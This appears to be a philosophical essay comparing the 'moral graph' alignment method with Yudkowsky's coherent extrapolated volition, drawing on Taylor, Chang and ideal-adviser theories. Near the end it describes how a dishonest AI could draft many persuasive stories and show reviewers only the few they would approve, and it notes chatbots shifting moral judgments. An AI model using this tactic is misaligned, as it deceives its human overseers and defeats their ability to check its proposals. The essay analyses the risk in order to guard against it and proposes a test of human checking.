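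Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts only where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. If the future depends on decisions that people have yet to make, it should keep their options open. A moral graph has no counterpart to this, because it records one moment and doesn't show where people's values are heading. Coherence resembles the majority rule for arrows but takes account of how strong people's wishes are, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It should also take less agreement to rule something out than to steer people towards one particular future. Yudkowsky made these rules optional in the same essay because he feared they would make it too hard for people to improve on his design.

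Finally, under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they want it to. Fred could decide that his hatred of Steve shouldn't count, and humanity could rewrite the whole procedure. Participants in the moral graph trial could edit their own cards, but they never voted on what "wiser" means, how many votes an arrow should require or whether to use PageRank.

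A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the best values might belong to a few unusually wise people. He replied that the AI could learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgment. Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser is circular, but an AI could ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster. It could then ask the resulting wiser self the same question. He said that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into a search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later statement of the same position, he insists that designers should not put their personal values directly into an AI.

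This is a fair warning about a moral graph for a superintelligence, because the designers' definition of wisdom would shape everything the system did, though it would be an absurd charge against a trial about three chatbot questions. The designers could reduce the problem by letting participants compare several definitions and checking whether the same cards win under each, but they could not remove it. Yudkowsky could not remove it either, and he admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

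### Whether the AI looks inside people

Klingefjord and colleagues' black-box description of coherent extrapolated volition does not fit the 2004 text. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might start from a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. His conclusion about Fred and Steve depends on looking inside Fred's head. When a reader asked whether the AI would look for trends in what people have wanted so far, he answered that he meant a detailed model of each individual.

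Their complaint still holds if it is about what people can see. Yudkowsky thought it would harm people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies instead of consulting an oracle. So the AI would be able to see how people think but would hide its own reasoning from them, whereas people can inspect a moral graph.

The lesson of the 2018 theorem also applies to a procedure with access to the brain. In Yudkowsky's account, Fred's hatred distorts his choices, and his belief that hatred never justifies killing expresses who he wants to be. Someone could describe the same brain the other way round, with hatred as what Fred truly wants and the belief as something his neighbours drilled into him. Most people would find the first description more sensible, but the brain readout would be the same for both. The procedure therefore needs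 a normative assumption about which parts of Fred count.

### Taylor on gains without a final standard

The designers define "wiser" without any final standard of goodness, and they justify this with an argument from Charles Taylor. *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) begins with abortion, where neither side seems able to convince the other. Taylor thinks people give up on moral argument too soon because they expect it to supply criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. Deep disagreements rarely have such criteria, but it may still be possible to show that moving from view X to view Y is a gain, and Taylor describes three ways to do this.

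In the first, Y explains the difficulties that X ran into. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's view removes the need for a mover to sustain motion, and it also explains why the Aristotelians were stuck. Nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which someone moves from Galileo to Aristotle and understands more.

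The second way applies when Y succeeds at something that holders of X never thought important but cannot ignore. Practitioners of the older science aimed to find humanity's place in a meaningful order and expected little from practical tinkering. They had no explanation for the enormous practical success of the new physics.

In the third, the move itself removes an error. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and vaguely assumes that he can't love someone he resents. Once he realises that he can feel both, he is sure that he loves her. He doesn't need a theory of love to know that his new view is better, because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Taylor believes this is the most common kind of practical reasoning in everyday life.

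Transition stories have the same shape, but the discipline and curiosity story is a weak example, because the reverse story, in which a dabbler learns to practise, seems just as plausible. If both are plausible, neither shows a gain by Taylor's standard. The experiment with reversed stories would therefore test both whether participants are easily persuaded and whether the change an arrow represents is plausible in only one direction, as the theory behind the method requires of a gain.

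The two cases also differ in who judges. Joe recognises his own confusion. A friend can suggest it, but the suggestion justifies his change of view only if he comes to agree. In a moral graph, bystanders decide whether an invented person was confused.

Taylor claims only that such arguments show Y is better than X, whatever turns out to be true in the end, and they may be irrelevant to someone who holds a third view. He also allows that reason may be unable to settle disagreements between people from very different cultures. A later paper, *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000), is more pessimistic. It argues that one of Taylor's arguments works at best for its own example and that the evidence for another is compatible with relativism. It adds that even if both succeeded, someone could still reject the better view without being irrational.

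The Religious Adherence participant described their change of mind about abortion as no longer neglecting a relevant consideration, which is a gain of Taylor's third kind. Many people who support abortion rights could describe leaving a strict church in the same way. Each account can persuade people who already agree about what the person had neglected, but it may do little to persuade anyone else.

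### Chang's more comprehensive values

The designers also count a value as wiser if it balances an older value with other things that matter, an idea they take from Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), Chang describes someone choosing between a career in deep-sea diving, which is more exciting, and one selling car insurance, which offers more financial security. The person may still judge that one career is better all things considered, and the puzzle is how excitement and security combine to produce that judgment. Chang suggests that "all things considered" stands for a more comprehensive value that has both as parts and determines how they relate.

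These values often have no name. Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, says this is typical of values that combine what is morally right with what is good for oneself, which makes them easy to overlook. A values card suits them quite well because it can list what a person attends to without naming the value. But the software in the trial only compared cards from the interviews, so if no participant had described the balancing value, no story could lead to it.

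A more comprehensive value must also preserve the values it combines, as respect can preserve honesty and tact. Igniting Curiosity doesn't preserve Inspiring Discipline, because none of its attentional policies involve sticking at something dull. The arrow between them therefore depends entirely on the claim that curiosity reveals what discipline was really for. If that claim is wrong, a chatbot that follows the winning card will neglect discipline.

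### Ideal advisers and single steps

Some theories define what is good for a person as what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want. These theories need a perfect judge, while neither philosopher's account does. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to the same family, though Yudkowsky gives wishes less weight the further they are from the present person. Such theories face three well-known objections.

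David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser who compares possible lives must know what each is like from the inside, and that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge. For example, someone who has lived many lives no longer knows what it is like to have known only one. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of you might be so different from you that its opinions would have no authority over your life. More recently, Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that the many ways to idealise a person may lead to different values, and that the person's present attitudes may not settle which way to use. At some point the person has to choose instead of waiting to discover the answer.

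Sobel's objection has little force against a single arrow in the moral graph, because a participant compares two values in one context and doesn't need to know every possible life. A smaller version of the problem remains, because most readers of a story about abortion have never had to decide whether to have one. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants could assess moral reasoning without having lived through the experience behind it, but their evidence is that participants largely agreed, and people can also agree about things they don't understand.

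Rosati's objection also has little force against a single step that a person accepts for themselves, but it gets stronger as the steps add up. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is then educated for years until he could design one. The original Fred might not recognise the person at the end, even if he agreed to every lesson. Similarly, the card PageRank ranks first can be several arrows away from a participant's own, even though that participant judged only three stories. The chains in the trial were short and the top cards were familiar ideas like critical thinking, so this is mainly a worry about larger graphs.

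Carlsmith's point applies even to a single arrow in the moral graph. The designers chose one idea of wisdom, and a different one, such as what a person would still endorse after living by it for a year, could reverse the arrow. Testing one step at a time makes the idealisation smaller and so easier for people to check, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

### Forks, circles and missing arrows

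Where a person's values end up can also depend on which step comes first. Suppose someone who values honesty hurts a friend with a blunt remark, learns to notice how their words affect people, and comes to value kindness. If instead a friend had lost a job because of this person's kind evasions, the person might have come to value frankness. Both changes correct a real mistake. But after the first change the person would see frankness as callous, and after the second they would see kindness as cowardly, so in neither case would they accept the other change.

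Yudkowsky would call this spread, and his AI would leave the choice open. Taylor's arguments don't rule it out, since two views can both improve on a third without either being better than the other. In a moral graph, two arrows would lead from the honesty card to two cards that nothing connects, but PageRank would still rank those two cards.

Majority voting can produce cycles of arrows even when every voter is consistent, but one person's real gains can also form a cycle. Suppose a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, and homework stops being a misery. Then they notice that everybody's projects have crowded out dinner together, so they put family life first. After some months of pleasant evenings, the homework isn't getting done, so they go back to discipline. Each change fixed something, but they can't all have made the parent wiser overall, because the parent ended up where they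 began. A short story about any one change would show the mistake the parent had corrected but not the one they were about to make.

When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, and never guess. He accepts that humanity may want nothing in the required sense. Klingefjord and colleagues also avoid forcing an answer, but they leave unresolved conflicts to the model's discretion, which is much less strict than stopping.

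It is also unclear what those unresolved conflicts are. According to Okapal, a critic of Chang's theory, its core idea is that every choice has a single comprehensive value that indicates the rational option. On that view, an unresolved conflict may only mean that nobody has yet described the right value. But Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, also argues that two things can be comparable without either being better and without being equally good. She calls this being on a par. The two careers might be on a par even for someone who fully understands how excitement and security fit together. So two cards may have no arrow between them for very different reasons, and a sensible chatbot would respond differently to each:

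| Why there is no arrow | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has compared the two cards | Ask people to compare them |
| People disagree about the direction | Explain both views |
| Nobody has described the balancing value | Look for one |
| The two values are on a par | Let the user choose |
| Groups are fighting over power | Leave it to a vote or another political process |

The graph does not record these reasons. Adding them would be easy for the first two rows, where the votes already contain the answer, and hard for the rest.

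### A superintelligence that adds arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could look for missing values and propose new arrows. People would check its proposals, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems that they can check in turn. The graph could then grow beyond anything its participants had thought of, and its winning cards would represent what people might come to value after many changes of mind. This is a form of extrapolation, and it fits Yudkowsky's account of distance, which depends partly on whether an extrapolation proceeds "by firm steps".

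Yudkowsky was much more hesitant about letting people check the result. He considered appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he worried that any really better future would contain something to horrify us. A judge from 1800 who was shown the America of 2000 could have vetoed two centuries of moral progress. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled at marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them.

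Checking one arrow at a time seems to help with this at first. Someone in 1800 who would reject the whole series of changes might accept the first one, and people can examine a single step more carefully than an entire future. But by the fortieth step, the AI may be asking people to compare two values that both seem strange to them. If the reviewers still hold today's values, they can't tell whether the step is a gain. Reviewers who have adopted the first 39 changes may be able to tell, but by then the AI has had a large part in forming the judgment that is supposed to keep it in check. In history, by contrast, different generations took the steps, and no single author wrote the arguments for all of them.

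Small errors would also accumulate. If each approved arrow had a 99% chance of being a real gain, independently of the others, the chance that every arrow in a chain was a real gain would be about 97% for three arrows and about 37% for 100. Later steps might correct earlier mistakes, but a bias that reviewers share, such as a weakness for stories about personal growth, would affect many arrows at once.

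A dishonest AI would be a worse problem, because it could choose what to submit. Suppose reviewers reject 98% of persuasive stories for bad changes. An AI that wanted one bad change could draft 500 stories for it, and reviewers would accept about ten. If it could predict their reactions, it would show them only those ten. Chatbots have already shifted people's moral judgments in ways that lasted for weeks, so this wouldn't require implausible powers of persuasion. Checking proposals works much better when the system that writes them is honest, and a moral graph cannot guarantee that system's honesty.

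The trial offers little evidence about any of this. GPT-4 wrote stories connecting cards drawn from interviews with people, and it never had to invent a value that no person had expressed. Even if participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own, those values came from other Americans who had spent about 15 minutes taking part online.

One of Yudkowsky's discarded rules would make the plan safer. He suggested that our distant future selves should find it easy to warn us against something and hard to make us do something we can't understand. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons beyond us, we should avoid destroying cheesecakes, but we shouldn't fill our lives with them on that basis. A superintelligence's arrows could work the same way. A proposal that people only partly understand might be enough to make a chatbot more cautious about some current practice,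 while a new value would guide its behaviour only after people held that value themselves. This would give up some of the speed that makes a superintelligent moral adviser attractive.

Researchers could test now how well people do this kind of checking. They could choose values that nearly everyone rejects when they see the cards alone, and ask a strong model to write the most convincing stories it can for moving towards them. They could then mix these with ordinary stories and count how many people approve each move. If a model from 2026 can persuade a careful majority to approve many of the moves towards rejected values, human checking would offer little protection against a superintelligence.
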